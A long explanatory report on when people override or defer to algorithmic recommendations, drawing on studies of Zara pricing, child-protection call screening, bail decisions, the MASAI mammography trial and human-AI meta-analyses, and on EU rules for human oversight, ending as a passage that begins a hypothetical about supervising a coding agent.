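People may make little use of a tool even after a trial has shown that it works. In *Believing in Analytics*, Caro and Sáez de Tejada Cuenca (2023) studied clearance sales at the fashion retailer Zara. In a 2008 pilot in two countries, a tool that recommended revenue-maximising prices raised clearance revenue by 5.8%. Zara gradually introduced the tool in other countries but left the final decision on prices to a manager for each country, whose pay rose with revenue. The company expected these managers to follow the recommendations voluntarily.

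| Decisions in the winter 2010 sale | Followed the recommendation | Set a lower price | Set a higher price |
|---|---|---|---|
| Countries where Zara owned the stores | 61.0% | 22.6% | 16.4% |
| Franchise countries | 46.4% | 38.5% | 15.1% |

These figures measure compliance, and reliance was probably lower. The researchers could not tell whether a manager who accepted a price had already intended to charge it. In at least half of cases, the tool recommended no further markdown, so a manager who did not plan to change the price would often have agreed with it by coincidence.

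Managers seem to have overridden the tool largely out of habit. Before it existed, they typically cut a price if the stock would not sell out before the end of the sale. The tool maximised revenue instead, which can mean leaving some stock unsold. If a shop has 100 dresses and can sell 60 of them at €20 or all of them at €10, selling out brings in €1,000, €200 less than selling 60. The probability of an override rose by about one percentage point for each extra week the stock would last at the current rate of sale. Managers who overrode the tool also tended to choose bigger markdowns than it had recommended.

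A heavier workload had opposite effects in countries where Zara owned its stores and countries where it franchised them. Each additional price category in a product group made managers of Zara's own stores 2.6 percentage points more likely to override the tool and franchise managers 1.5 points less likely. Caro and Sáez de Tejada Cuenca suggest that franchise managers relied on the tool for harder problems. Managers of Zara's own stores worked side by side at headquarters in Spain and may have felt they had to prove themselves. The franchise result is only weakly significant, but the contrast is a reason not to assume that busy people always accept a tool's recommendations.

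Zara made two changes to the screen to draw attention to revenue. From summer 2011, managers could see their revenue as a share of what the stock would have brought in at full price. This had no clear effect. A year later, Zara added each manager's own figure for the same week of the previous year, and compliance in franchise countries rose by about 9.5 percentage points relative to countries with Zara's own stores. A manager may not know whether earning 43% of full value is good, but she can see that it is worse than the 48% she earned a year earlier.

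Every manager got the second change at the same time, so the researchers used the managers of Zara's own stores as the comparison group. They reason that the change would mainly affect franchises because the managers of Zara's own stores had helped design the tool's screen. It may still have affected both groups, in which case the estimate captures only the difference between the two effects. Compliance rose by about 15 points among the quarter of franchise managers who had complied least and fell by about five among the quarter who had complied most. Some of this convergence would have happened without any change to the screen, because people with unusually low or high figures one year tend to be closer to average the next.

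Revenue also improved between 2010 and 2013 as compliance rose, but other things about the business could have changed in those years. Apart from the pilot, there is no direct evidence that particular overrides lost money. A price cut made because a rival had opened across the street would count as an override in the data, just like one made to empty the stockroom.

### Using workers' forecasts as an input

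Following Zara's tool took no more effort than overriding it, but workers in a Japanese vending-machine business had to do extra work to follow recommendations. In *When Will Workers Follow an Algorithm?*, Kawaguchi developed an algorithm that chose each machine's products every week and learned from the sales. It increased revenue in simulations, but workers in the field experiment, who received its choices as advice, mostly ignored them despite a financial incentive to raise sales. According to a summary by the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology, HKUST (2022), workers gave the extra burden as their main reason. High performers were more likely to ignore the advice.

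Workers complied a little more when they had influence over the algorithm. The researchers asked them to predict new products' sales and used the predictions as the algorithm's starting values. Some workers then followed the algorithm, and this time the high performers were more likely to do so. A later summary, HKUST (2023), describes the overall increase as slight and reports that the experiment did not raise revenue.

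The workers had process control, since they influenced the advice before they saw it. Cheng and Chouldechova found that letting online participants change a model's inputs did not reduce aversion. But those participants could only change which factors the model used, while the vending-machine workers could add new information because they knew their own machines.

But compliance may have increased only because the advice moved towards the worker's own opinion. If she predicts that a new iced coffee will sell well, an algorithm that starts from her prediction is more likely to recommend iced coffee, which she wanted to stock anyway. Her compliance rises without any change in her attitude. An experimenter could check this by using her predictions for two sets of machines and telling her so for only one. If she complied equally with both, this explanation would be right.

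The workers' complaint about the burden also suggests a limit to what control can achieve. In the forecasting experiments, someone who accepted the model's figure had nothing more to do, but a vending-machine worker who accepts a new assortment has to load different drinks, and influence over the algorithm doesn't make that quicker. Workers might have complied more if the company had limited the number of changes per visit.

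### What staff know that the system does not

Good overrides at Zalando and the car-parts retailer seem to have come from private information. An experiment in Peru shows how much an organisation can lose by taking decisions away from the people who have such information. The country's environmental enforcement agency had a large backlog of cases against companies in 2023, and managers normally decided which legal analyst would handle each case. Ferreira and Cermeño León (2026), in *Automated Assignment and Bureaucrat Productivity*, randomly assigned analysts to receive their cases from either managers or an optimisation algorithm. The experiment covered 1,405 cases and 95 analysts.

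The algorithm spread the load evenly, using the complexity of each case, its legal deadline and the expected time for each stage. Analysts finished roughly 40% of cases on time under managers, and the rate was about five percentage points lower with the algorithm's lists. Fines, appeals and the results of appeals did not differ detectably, so the faster work under managers did not seem to come at the expense of quality.

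The researchers attribute the difference to how cases were matched to analysts. Managers gave complex cases to experienced analysts, and the algorithm did not. Managers also knew from daily contact who wrote well and who was reliable under pressure, which the agency's records did not show. The agency ran the algorithm before some of the analysts had been hired, so it prepared their lists without knowing who they would be.

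The researchers also randomly chose some cases to display suggested completion dates, regardless of who had assigned them. The dates raised timely completion by about four percentage points, mostly among cases that managers had assigned. The agency could therefore have used the software's scheduling while leaving managers to match people with cases. No group of managers could correct the algorithm's lists, so the experiment did not test decision control directly. It also compared managers with only one tool, and a version that took experience into account might have fallen less far behind them. Software can easily use years of service, but a reputation for staying calm under pressure is harder to record.

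Research on sales forecasting gives a better idea of which private information helps. Feddersen reviewed several studies of firms. Most date from the 1980s and 1990s, so they involve much simpler statistical models than today's.

- Blattberg and Hoch (1990) examined forecasts in five companies and calculated that managers' forecasts explained, on average, 25% of the variation that the statistical model left unexplained. Combining the two improved accuracy.
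- Edmundson and colleagues (1988) found that knowledge of the particular product made forecasts significantly more accurate, but general knowledge of the industry did not.
- Sanders and Ritzman (1992) found that experienced warehouse planners did better than a statistical method where demand varied a lot, and about equally well where it was stable.
- Mathews and Diamantopoulos, in a series of studies of a British healthcare company, found that managers were good at choosing inaccurate forecasts to revise. Their large changes were more likely to help than their small ones.
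- Fildes and Goodwin (2021) found that large downward changes at a British pharmaceutical company improved forecasts, while upward changes, especially small ones, made them worse on average.

Unlike Sele and Chugunova's participants, the healthcare managers were able to find the forecasts with the biggest errors, presumably because they heard about new contracts and lost customers. The pattern in the pharmaceutical company also fits this explanation, since a planner who halves a forecast has probably heard definite bad news, while one who adds 3% may just be hopeful.

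This evidence is a reason to avoid tight caps on the size of changes in such jobs, because caps would block the large cuts that helped while still allowing the small increases that did harm. A firm might do better to require a reason for every change. Planners could enter "lost the hospital contract" in a few seconds, but would struggle to justify a 3% change. The firm would also have a record of what its model was missing.

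Designers can build users' private information into an algorithm. Huelden and colleagues report that Karlinsky-Shichor and Netzer (2023) built a model of salespeople at a business-to-business company from their past pricing decisions, and that its recommendations raised profits in a field experiment. Caro and Sáez de Tejada Cuenca list several other studies in which designers improved an algorithm after learning why its users departed from it. One is by Sun and colleagues, who later published *Predicting Human Discretion to Adjust Algorithmic Prescription*, a large field experiment in warehouse operations.

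Warehouse packing illustrates why planning for people's deviations can work better than insisting on compliance. Suppose software calculates that an order will fit into a small box. The packer tries, finds that a bulky coat has to be folded twice, and fetches a bigger box. If packers do this with most orders of coats, the software can recommend the bigger box from the start. That recommendation seems less efficient because the order could fit into less cardboard, but packers end up using the same box and save a trip. Grand-Clément and Pauphilet make a similar theoretical case for accounting for likely deviations when calculating recommendations.

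### Call screeners who saw the wrong scores

Researchers can rarely tell that a particular recommendation was wrong when someone received it. A software fault made this possible at a child-protection hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania. In *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020) studied whether staff there overrode the wrong recommendations.

The hotline's workers decide whether to investigate calls alleging child abuse or neglect. In August 2016, the county gave them a tool that displayed a score from 1 to 20. Statistical models calculated the score from administrative records, predicting whether the authorities would remove the child from home and whether someone would call about the child again. If the predicted risk of removal scored 18 or higher, the tool labelled the call a "mandatory screen-in". Workers needed a supervisor's approval to close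 such a call without investigation.

The tool changed which calls workers investigated, although the overall share stayed at about 45%. Among calls whose correct scores qualified for the mandatory label, workers investigated 71% after the tool's introduction, up from 58% before.

The fault caused some database queries to return zeros, so the tool displayed wrong scores for some calls. Most were close to the correct figure, but others were many points off. De-Arteaga and colleagues later recalculated the scores and compared them with workers' decisions up to December 2017.

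Workers investigated 66% of the calls that the tool labelled mandatory, overriding the label about a third of the time even though they needed approval to do so. When the label was a mistake, they overrode it 43% of the time. They were even better at noticing scores that were too low. The next table covers calls with a displayed score of 11 to 15.

| | Share that workers investigated | Share of investigations that led to services for the family |
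|---|---|---|
| Correct score was higher than the displayed score | Almost 60% | More than half |
| Displayed score was correct or too high | Around 30% | 15% |

Among calls that should have had the mandatory label, workers investigated about the same share whatever score they saw, even if it was more than 12 points too low. They corrected less for scores that were too high. Except in the highest range, they treated these calls much like calls with accurate scores.

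The workers detected errors much better than participants in most of the experiments described earlier, but this fault was unusually easy to catch. It corrupted the tool's inputs, while workers could still consult the correct records and hear the caller. A worker who reads that a parent has two convictions for violence has good reason to distrust a score calculated as if there were none. If the model had produced a wrong score from correct records, workers would have had less to go on. They had also learned to screen calls before the tool existed, and De-Arteaga and colleagues ask whether later recruits would do as well.

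The tool gave no explanation for its scores. A list of the facts behind each score might have exposed the zeros, but workers might also have trusted the list and stopped checking the original records.

The recalculated scores are also an imperfect standard. Some differed from the displayed scores because officials updated the records after the call, for example by naming a different person as the perpetrator. If an investigation led to the update, the worker's decision to investigate could have raised the recalculated score, making the worker's judgment look better than it was. The researchers expect that such updates mattered less than the fault.

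### Outcomes that nobody observes

Allegheny County knows how many investigations led to services, but when a worker closes a call, nobody visits the family to find out whether that was right. Researchers call this the selective labels problem, in which outcomes are known only for cases where someone made a particular decision. It affects most studies of overrides. For example, Zara could see how many dresses it sold at the manager's price, but not how many it would have sold at the tool's price.

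A conclusion can be fairly safe despite missing outcomes if they would have to be very unusual to overturn it. Of every 100 calls with a displayed score of 11 to 15 that was too low, workers investigated about 60, and at least 30 led to services. Of every 100 calls in the same range whose scores were correct or too high, workers investigated about 30, and four or five led to services. If the second group needed services as often as the first, at least 36% of the 70 calls that workers didn't investigate would have needed them, compared with 15% of those they did. Workers would have had to be much worse than chance at choosing which calls to investigate, which is unlikely. However, the decision to provide services is another official's judgement, so the comparison doesn't prove that children in the underrated calls were in more danger.

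The problem is worst in bail decisions. Suppose an algorithm recommends releasing 600 of 1,000 defendants and detaining 400. A judge follows most of its recommendations but detains 100 people it would release and releases 100 it would detain. Of the 100 she released, 30 miss their court date. The jail population is the same size as under the algorithm, so her overrides were an improvement if more than 30 of the 100 she detained would have missed court. But nobody can observe how many would have, because they were in jail.

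The record of similar defendants whom the judge released is not a reliable guide to what those she detained would have done. Of the 500 defendants she released in line with the algorithm, 50 (10%) missed court. If the 100 she detained were like them, only ten would have missed court, and her overrides made things worse. But she may have detained them because of something she saw in the courtroom, such as a defendant announcing that he would never come back, in which case they differed from those she released even if their scores were the same.

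A comparison with another judge can help if the court assigns cases at random. Suppose a more lenient judge receives a similar 1,000 defendants and releases all 600 that the algorithm recommends for release, of whom 90 miss court. The stricter judge's 600 should have been about equally risky. Since 50 of the 500 she released missed court, about 40 of the 100 she detained would probably have missed it too. That is more than 30, so her overrides improved on the algorithm's recommendations.

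Zalando did not need a calculation like this because it could block overrides at random and measure the results. A court could hardly release people at random against a judge's decision. A child-protection agency is in a similar position, though it could investigate a random sample of the calls that its workers had decided to close. Some families would get an unnecessary visit, but the agency would also find children whom both the tool and the worker had missed.

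### Judges and risk scores

Risk scores have changed judges' decisions less than supporters expected. De-Arteaga and colleagues reviewed research on pretrial decisions from before 2020, which found either no effect on the number of people in jail or a much smaller fall than reformers had hoped. They report a consensus that these results are largely due to wide differences in how far judges follow the scores.

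Selective compliance can also create unfairness that is absent from the recommendations. In the same review, De-Arteaga and colleagues describe Albright's 2019 study of bail in Kentucky, where the racial gap in detention widened after judges began to receive risk scores. Judges in whiter counties followed the scores more closely, and judges overrode low and moderate scores more often for black defendants than for white ones. Green and Chen's online participants similarly resisted predictions of higher risk mainly for white defendants. In Allegheny County, by contrast, workers' response to the tool varied little with the child's race or the poverty of the neighbourhood.

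Judges in Maryland also received some faulty sentencing recommendations, because people had miscalculated them. According to De-Arteaga and colleagues, the judges tended to discount mistakenly harsh recommendations but were more likely to follow mistakenly lenient ones for violent offences. The hotline workers had done nearly the reverse, correcting scores that were too low more reliably than scores that were too high. An organisation therefore can't assume that reviewers who catch many errors in one direction will also catch errors in the other.

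Huelden and colleagues cite research on bail by Angelova, Dobbie and Yang to support the point that a judge who overrides an algorithm can add private knowledge or bring back human mistakes and biases. Angelova and colleagues' evidence suggests that judges on the whole use algorithmic recommendations too little. Some judges may still improve on an algorithm, and a court that could identify them might give them more discretion than their colleagues.

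Identifying them takes many cases. The stricter judge in the earlier example seemed to beat the algorithm by ten percentage points. About 40% of the people she detained against its advice would have missed court, compared with 30% of those she released against it. With 1,000 cases for each judge, the margin of error on that difference is about 23 points, so she could easily be worse than the algorithm. With 10,000 cases each, the margin would be about seven points, but by the time she had decided that many, her habits, the algorithm and the defendants might all have changed.

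## Human review compared with automatic decisions

A court has to give all its judges the same discretion until it knows which of them improve on an algorithm. Most employers are in a similar position. They can let staff change any recommendation, limit the changes, ask staff to review only selected cases, or automate the decisions. These four designs differ in accuracy, staff time, speed, who is responsible for mistakes, and how well they work when conditions change.

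### Whether people and AI do better together

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments from 74 papers published between January 2020 and June 2023. Every experiment measured how well people and the AI did separately and together. In more than 95% of the systems, a person made the final decision after seeing the AI's output. The results therefore mostly describe systems in which people could freely override the AI's advice, and show little about caps on overrides or selective review.

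The researchers calculated 370 effect sizes using Hedges' g, which divides the difference between two average scores by their standard deviation and corrects for small samples. For example, if test scores have a standard deviation of ten points, a g of 0.5 means a difference of five points.

| People and AI together, compared with | Average effect (g) | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| People alone | 0.64 | 0.53 to 0.74 |
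| The better of people or AI alone | −0.23 | −0.39 to −0.07 |
| The better of the two, when choosing between set options | −0.27 | −0.44 to −0.10 |
| The better of the two, when creating content | 0.19 | −0.09 to 0.48 |
| The better of the two, where people did better alone | 0.46 | 0.28 to 0.66 |
| The better of the two, where AI did better alone | −0.54 | −0.71 to −0.37 |

AI usually helped people, but people and AI together usually did worse than the better of the two alone. Combining them led to a loss on decision tasks. For creating content, such as writing or making images, the gain was not significantly different from zero, but it was significantly better than the result for decisions. Approving claims and setting risk scores are decision tasks.

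The last two rows suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at knowing when to trust the AI. Vaccaro and colleagues illustrate this with an experiment that used the same interface and an equally accurate AI for different tasks. In classifying birds, people alone were right 81% of the time, the AI 73%, and the two together 90%. In spotting fake hotel reviews, people alone were right 55% of the time, the AI 73%, and the two together 69%. If the mistakes of people and AI were unrelated, someone who always knew which to believe would have been right about 95% of the time on the birds and 88% on the reviews. Participants achieved most of the possible gain on the birds, but on the reviews they did worse with the AI than the AI did alone.

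Comparing the combination with the better of people or AI alone is a demanding test. The researchers could see from the results which had done better, whereas an employer has to know in advance. Where people and AI are about equally good, chance also affects which scores higher, so the combination is compared with whichever was luckier. This could exaggerate the average loss, though it matters less where the AI was far ahead. The experiments also varied so much that the average is a poor guide to any particular workplace.

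Later work has qualified the result but not overturned it. *Confirmation bias* (2025), a paper on the oversight of AI, points out that Vaccaro and colleagues found no overall effect in either direction in the studies from 2022 and 2023. *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* (2025) re-analysed the 74 papers and found that most of the experiments never told participants whether they had been right. Humans and AI together seemed to do somewhat better in studies that did, but the evidence is tentative. Feedback does not always help, since it made people's predictions about defendants and borrowers worse in Green and Chen's experiment.

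The same three researchers have since repeated the exercise for generative AI, covering 420 papers and 1,955 effect sizes as of October 2026 (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026, *AutoAnalysis*). People with AI did better than people alone (g = 0.53) but worse than the better of people alone and AI alone (g = −0.35). The second figure comes from only 54 of the 451 experiments, because the others did not test the AI alone. Without eight outlying experiments, the loss shrinks to −0.20 but is still significant.

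This synthesis excludes experiments with simple predictive models, so it adds no new evidence on the forecasting and risk-scoring tools described earlier. AI agents searched for papers, selected them and extracted the data. The researchers checked samples of 30 papers at each stage, and a second AI agreed with 90% of the decisions on abstracts and 83% of those on full papers. Errors may remain, but they are unlikely to have reproduced the pattern of the 2024 study, which covered an almost entirely different set of experiments.

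The new synthesis also found better results where people and AI divided the work, for instance by handling different sub-tasks. The researchers call this analysis exploratory because they did not correct for the number of comparisons and because such experiments may differ from the rest in other ways. In 2024, the same researchers found only three experiments that assigned sub-tasks in advance, with an average gain of 0.22 that could easily have been due to chance.

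### Sending only doubtful cases to a person

Selective review divides the work by case. Computer scientists call it deferral, and the basic procedure is short:

1. The model estimates the probability that the answer is yes, such as the probability that an applicant qualifies for a benefit.
2. The system takes this probability or its complement, whichever is larger, as its confidence. An estimate of 97% and an estimate of 3% both give a confidence of 97%, since the model is equally sure of a yes and a no.
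3. If the confidence reaches a set threshold, the model's answer takes effect.
4. Otherwise, the case goes to a person.

Suppose a city office receives 1,000 applications a week for a childcare subsidy. The software gives 800 of its recommendations a high confidence rating, and 20 of those (2.5%) are wrong. It gives the other 200 a low rating, and 60 of those (30%) are wrong. A caseworker who reads an application along with the recommendation rejects 40% of the wrong recommendations and 5% of the right ones, and needs three minutes for each application.

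With free override, the reviewer reads all 1,000 applications. She corrects 32 of the AI's 80 mistakes but adds 46 by rejecting correct recommendations, so 94 decisions are wrong. With selective review, she reads only the 200 doubtful applications. She corrects 24 mistakes there and adds seven, which leaves 43 wrong decisions. The 20 mistakes among the other 800 applications bring the total to 63.

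A limit on the size of changes makes no sense for a yes-or-no decision, but the office could limit how many changes the reviewer makes. She would normally make 78 a week. If the office allows her 39 and she works through the pile in order, she uses them up halfway through, and the remaining recommendations take effect without her reading them.

| Design | Wrong decisions | Hours of reading | Applications settled without waiting for her |
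|---|---|---|---|
| Free override | 94 | 50 | 0 |
| At most 39 changes | 87 | 25 | 500 |
| Selective review | 63 | 10 | 800 |
| Automation | 80 | 0 | 1,000 |

A reviewer who can make only a limited number of changes would do better to save them for the clearest mistakes. But she would then have to read everything before deciding which changes to make, so the limit would save no time. A cap on the size of changes to a forecast has the same drawback, since the planner still has to look at every forecast.

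Selective review comes out best because the caseworker is the same person in both groups of applications but has far more mistakes to find in one of them. Let e be the share of recommendations in a group that are wrong, c the share of wrong ones that she corrects, and w the share of right ones that she rejects. Her review lowers the number of wrong decisions in the group only if

c × e > w × (1 − e)

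With c at 40% and w at 5%, her review reduces errors only if e is more than one in nine, a level that the doubtful applications well exceed and the confident ones fall well below. This is the earlier break-even condition for people who have to use a model, applied to one group of cases at a time. If the software's confidence is accurate, the office should automate decisions with a confidence above 89% and send her the rest, or somewhat fewer if her time is expensive.

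The formula also shows how selective review can fail. Applications that are hard for the software to assess may also be hard for the caseworker. Suppose that in the doubtful group she corrects only 30% of the wrong recommendations and rejects 20% of the right ones. She then corrects 18 mistakes and adds 28, so the total rises to 90, more than under automation. An office has to test how well its staff decide doubtful cases before giving them those cases, because they may not do better than the software.

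It should also test whether they do better without the recommendation. If the caseworker would get 15% of the doubtful applications wrong on her own, she would make 30 mistakes, compared with 43 when she sees the software's answer. Showing her an answer that is wrong nearly a third of the time may do more harm than good, especially since people sometimes abandon a correct verdict when an AI disagrees.

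### Mammograms with one reader or two

The best evidence on selective review in practice comes from MASAI, a Swedish trial of breast cancer screening. Traditionally, two radiologists read every mammogram. According to Lund University, an AI in the trial gave each scan a risk score that determined whether one or two radiologists would read it. The AI also marked suspicious findings for them. At least one radiologist still read every scan, so the AI never cleared anyone by itself.

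The most recent results are in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*, which Gommers, Hernstrom, Josefsson and colleagues published in *The Lancet* in January 2026. They counted interval cancers, which are cancers that screening did not detect but doctors diagnosed before the next screening or within two years. Many missed cancers eventually cause symptoms, so this count is a good test of whether fewer readings led to more missed cancers.

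The trial randomly assigned 105,934 women to AI-supported screening or ordinary double reading. HealthDay (2026) reports interval cancer rates of 1.55 per 1,000 women with AI support and 1.76 without. The researchers concluded that AI-supported screening was non-inferior, meaning that any increase in interval cancers was smaller than a margin they had set in advance.

Some reports went further. The cancer news site ecancer wrote that AI support reduced later diagnoses by 12%. That corresponds to about 82 cancers with AI support and 93 without it, a difference of 11 with a margin of error of about 26. The trial is therefore good evidence that the new arrangement is not much worse, but not that it prevents interval cancers.

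Other measures were more clearly favourable. According to epocrates, a medical reference service, specificity was 98.5% both with AI support and under double reading, so AI support caused no more false alarms among healthy women. Sensitivity, the share of cancers that screening found, was significantly higher with AI support than the 73.8% under double reading. ICT&health's *AI-supported mammography leads to fewer aggressive breast cancers* (2026) lists earlier results from the same trial, including a 44% cut in scan-reading work and a 29% increase in cancers found. A 44% cut from two readings per scan leaves an average of about 1.1, so the great majority of scans had a single reader.

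It is harder to tell which part of the arrangement produced these results. For every woman in the AI group, the AI both allocated the readings and marked suspicious areas. The marks may have helped readers find the extra cancers, while the allocation saved labour. If so, keeping two readers for every scan and adding the marks could find still more cancers, but would cost much more. A trial with a third group, in which the AI only allocated the readings, would separate the two effects.

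The MASAI trial also didn't include a group whose scans were read only by the AI. Its results therefore don't conflict with Agarwal and colleagues' conclusion that it is usually best to give a case to either a radiologist or an AI, rather than both. MASAI shows that one radiologist with AI support can replace two radiologists for most scans, but not whether that radiologist improves on the AI alone.

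### When conditions change

Selective review depends on the software reporting low confidence when it is likely to be wrong. Suppose the city extends the childcare subsidy to self-employed parents, but nobody updates the software. It keeps refusing these parents with high confidence, and its mistakes among the 800 confident cases rise from 20 to 120. The table is based on the assumption that the caseworker is no better at spotting these mistakes than any others.

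| Design | Wrong decisions before the change | Wrong decisions after the change |
|---|---|---|
| Free override | 94 | 149 |
| At most 39 changes | 87 | 169 |
| Selective review | 63 | 163 |
| Automation | 80 | 180 |

Free override goes from worst to best. In practice its advantage could be much larger, because a caseworker who has heard about the new rule should notice most of these refusals. With selective review she would never see them, since the software does not flag them as doubtful. The limit on changes does badly because more recommendations need changing, so she reaches the limit sooner.

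A known change is easy to handle, because the office can send every application from a self-employed parent to the caseworker, however confident the software is. Changes that nobody has noticed are harder, and people reviewing individual cases may not help much. *Confirmation bias* cites experiments by Liu and colleagues (2021) on three difficult tasks, in which people working with an AI did not outperform the AI alone, even on examples unlike those in its training data.

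But caseworkers can also notice that a system has broken down, which is different from correcting each of its decisions. A caseworker who sees five odd refusals in a morning can tell her manager, who can switch the software off. Suppose this happens within a week under free override, but the fault goes unnoticed for ten weeks under selective review. The fault would then cause about 55 extra wrong decisions under free override and 1,000 under selective review. Free override leads to 31 more mistakes than selective review each ordinary week, so it would be more accurate overall only if such faults happened more than about once in 30 weeks.

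Auditing can provide most of this protection without full review. Each week, the office could check 100 of the 800 confident decisions at random, spending 15 minutes on each to work out the right answer. It would normally find two or three mistakes, but about 15 after the change in the rules. If it investigated whenever an audit found eight or more, it would almost always catch the fault in the first week, and it would have a false alarm in fewer than one ordinary week in 200. Including the ten hours for the doubtful cases, this would take 35 hours a week, compared with 50 for reading everything.

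Audits work only where someone can establish the right answer. An auditor can check whether a parent is self-employed, but can't yet check whether a borrower will repay a loan in 2029. For decisions like the loan, the office can watch for other signs of change, such as a sudden rise in refusals or in unfamiliar kinds of applications.

### Green's case against oversight rules

Many governments require human review of algorithmic decisions regardless of how well the review works. Ben Green (2022) surveyed 41 such policies in *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*. He argues that the policies are based on the assumption that people can oversee algorithms effectively, when the evidence suggests they can't. That evidence includes his experiment with Chen, in which people shown a model's predictions did worse than the model alone.

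Working conditions add to the problem. Green told the *Financial Times* that human overseers have tight schedules and many cases to review (republished by his university's Ford School, 2025). If the caseworker must review 1,000 applications in a 35-hour week, she has about two minutes for each, less than the three minutes allowed in the example.

Green's more original argument is that when people can't do what a policy requires, the policy makes a flawed algorithm look safe without fixing anything. Agencies become more willing to adopt such algorithms, and they and their suppliers can blame the human reviewer when things go wrong. In the city office, free override produced more wrong decisions than automation, but it would probably be easier to defend at a public meeting, judging by Hermstrüwer and Langenbach's fairness ratings.

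He proposes replacing human oversight with institutional oversight as the main safeguard. An agency would have to justify using an algorithm for the decision and show evidence that any planned human oversight will work. The public would then review this justification through a democratic process, and the agency could adopt the algorithm only with approval. The city office, for instance, would have to test its caseworkers on the doubtful applications before claiming that they will catch the software's mistakes.

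This still allows human review, and it would have exposed the weakness of free override in the example. But the evidence against reviewers is more mixed than Green's conclusion suggests. Allegheny County's call screeners, for example, caught many faulty scores, though they had unusually good information. And when an agency can't get an algorithm approved, officials keep making the decisions without one. In the 2024 meta-analysis, people working alone generally did worse than people with an AI, so a demanding approval process can also let bad decisions continue.

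A different reply is that accuracy is only one purpose of review. Someone whose application fails may want a person who can explain the decision and has the authority to reverse it. Review may also reveal failures that nobody thought to test for. The EU's rules on oversight require that overseers be able to detect "anomalies, dysfunctions and unexpected performance".

These purposes are legitimate, but most do not require a person to review every case in advance. An appeal gives the applicant someone to argue with, and audits can detect unfamiliar failures. The designs differ most in accountability. With free override, the caseworker's name is on all 1,000 decisions, including those she had two minutes to read. With a limit on changes, she may have to answer for a refusal that she knew was wrong but could not correct because she had used up her changes. Selective review makes her responsible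 for the 200 applications she decides and the office responsible for the other 800. With automation, the office is clearly responsible for everything, but an applicant gets an explanation only if the office assigns someone to provide one.

Governments still rely on human review. Spatola (2026), in *AI Efficiency Can Undermine Accountability Even With Humans in the Loop*, notes that the White House's national AI framework and new state legislation include it, but questions whether such review preserves accountability. A reviewer is meaningfully accountable only if she has the time, information and authority to decide differently.

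### What European law requires

The EU's AI Act requires human oversight of systems that it classifies as high-risk. These include many systems for hiring, credit scoring and public benefits, as well as AI in regulated products such as medical devices. Under the text on the European Commission's *Article 14* page, providers must design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the people responsible must be able to:

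- understand the system's capacities and limits, and monitor it for anomalies
- remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on its output
- interpret the output correctly
- decide in any particular situation not to use the system, or to disregard, override or reverse its output
- intervene in its operation or stop it safely

Article 14 of the EU AI Act does not generally require a person to approve each decision. The main exception is remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces in a crowd, where at least two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it. EU or national law can waive this requirement for policing, migration, border control and asylum where the requirement would be disproportionate.

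Selective review therefore seems compatible with Article 14, as long as staff can also step in and reverse the automatic decisions. A strict cap is harder to reconcile with it. A caseworker who has used up her 39 changes can no longer override any output, and a hiring manager who may move a candidate's score by only two points can't really disregard that score. A cap that a supervisor can lift would probably be safer, much as Allegheny County's screeners could close high-scoring calls with a supervisor's approval.

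The AI Act's duty on automation bias is limited, because it requires only that reviewers be able to remain aware of the bias. *Automation bias in the AI Act*, a legal analysis, argues that the Act focuses on providers and does not adequately address design and context as causes of the bias. A provider can include a warning in the manual, but the employer decides how much time a caseworker has to review each application.

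These duties do not apply yet. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them because technical standards and national authorities were not ready.

| Systems | Article 14 applies from |
|---|---|
| High-risk uses listed in Annex III, such as hiring and public benefits | 2 December 2027 |
| High-risk AI in products covered by Annex I, such as medical devices | 2 August 2028 |

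Systems on the market before these dates are generally exempt unless their design later changes significantly. Providers and users of high-risk systems intended for public authorities must still comply by 2 August 2030. The city office could therefore keep using an old system without the Act's oversight measures for several years.

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since May 2018, gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects on them. AK Europa (2026), the Brussels office of Austria's Chamber of Labour, describes this as a general ban with exceptions. An organisation may automate such a decision if a contract makes it necessary, the person explicitly consents, or EU or national law authorises it with suitable safeguards. An organisation that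 relies on a contract or consent must at least let the person ask for human intervention, give their point of view and contest the decision.

Article 22 concerns whether a human takes part in the decision, and Article 14 concerns whether that human can do the job. In the city office, the 800 applications that the software decides under selective review would need one of Article 22's exceptions. Free override might need none, although it leads to more wrong decisions. The office could lawfully use selective review if legislation authorised the automatic decisions and gave applicants a way to challenge them. MASAI does not have this problem because a radiologist reads every scan.

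The rule also creates an incentive to add a reviewer in name only. A commentary in Tech Policy Press argues that companies can avoid the GDPR's protections by simply setting up a human review department. The law is somewhat stricter. In a 2023 case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, the EU's Court of Justice held that calculating a credit score can itself be an automated decision if a lender relies heavily on the score when deciding whether to grant a loan. An official who approves every recommendation in two seconds would probably not satisfy a court, but the court would first have to find out that she works this way.

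The Omnibus on AI did not change Article 22. A separate Commission proposal to amend the GDPR would loosen it, and EDRi (2026), a network of digital rights groups, objected that the proposal abandons the current structure of a prohibition with limited exceptions. Member states also seemed reluctant, since their compromise text appeared to have dropped the change, according to EDRi's *Assessment of the first draft* (2026), published in March. The Council of the EU, which represents member states, agreed its position on the whole proposal on 21 October 2026. According to The Paypers' *EU Council backs GDPR change on AI data use* (2026), the European Parliament has yet to adopt its own position, and the two must then negotiate a final text. Until they do, Article 22 continues to apply in its original form.

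## How users supervise AI agents

The city office's software makes one recommendation per application, and a caseworker can check it before it takes effect. An AI agent can use tools, such as a command line or a web browser, to carry out dozens of actions from one instruction. Each action depends on the ones before it, so a user who wants control also has to decide when to step in. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* argues that developers can choose how much an agent does alone, however capable it becomes.

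### One coding task under four kinds of supervision

Suppose a developer at an online shop asks an agent to fix a bug that charges some customers twice for delivery. The agent will edit two files, write a test, run a script that resets the test database, run the test and send the changes to the company's shared code. Unknown to her, an old settings file points the reset script at the live database, so running the script would delete real orders.

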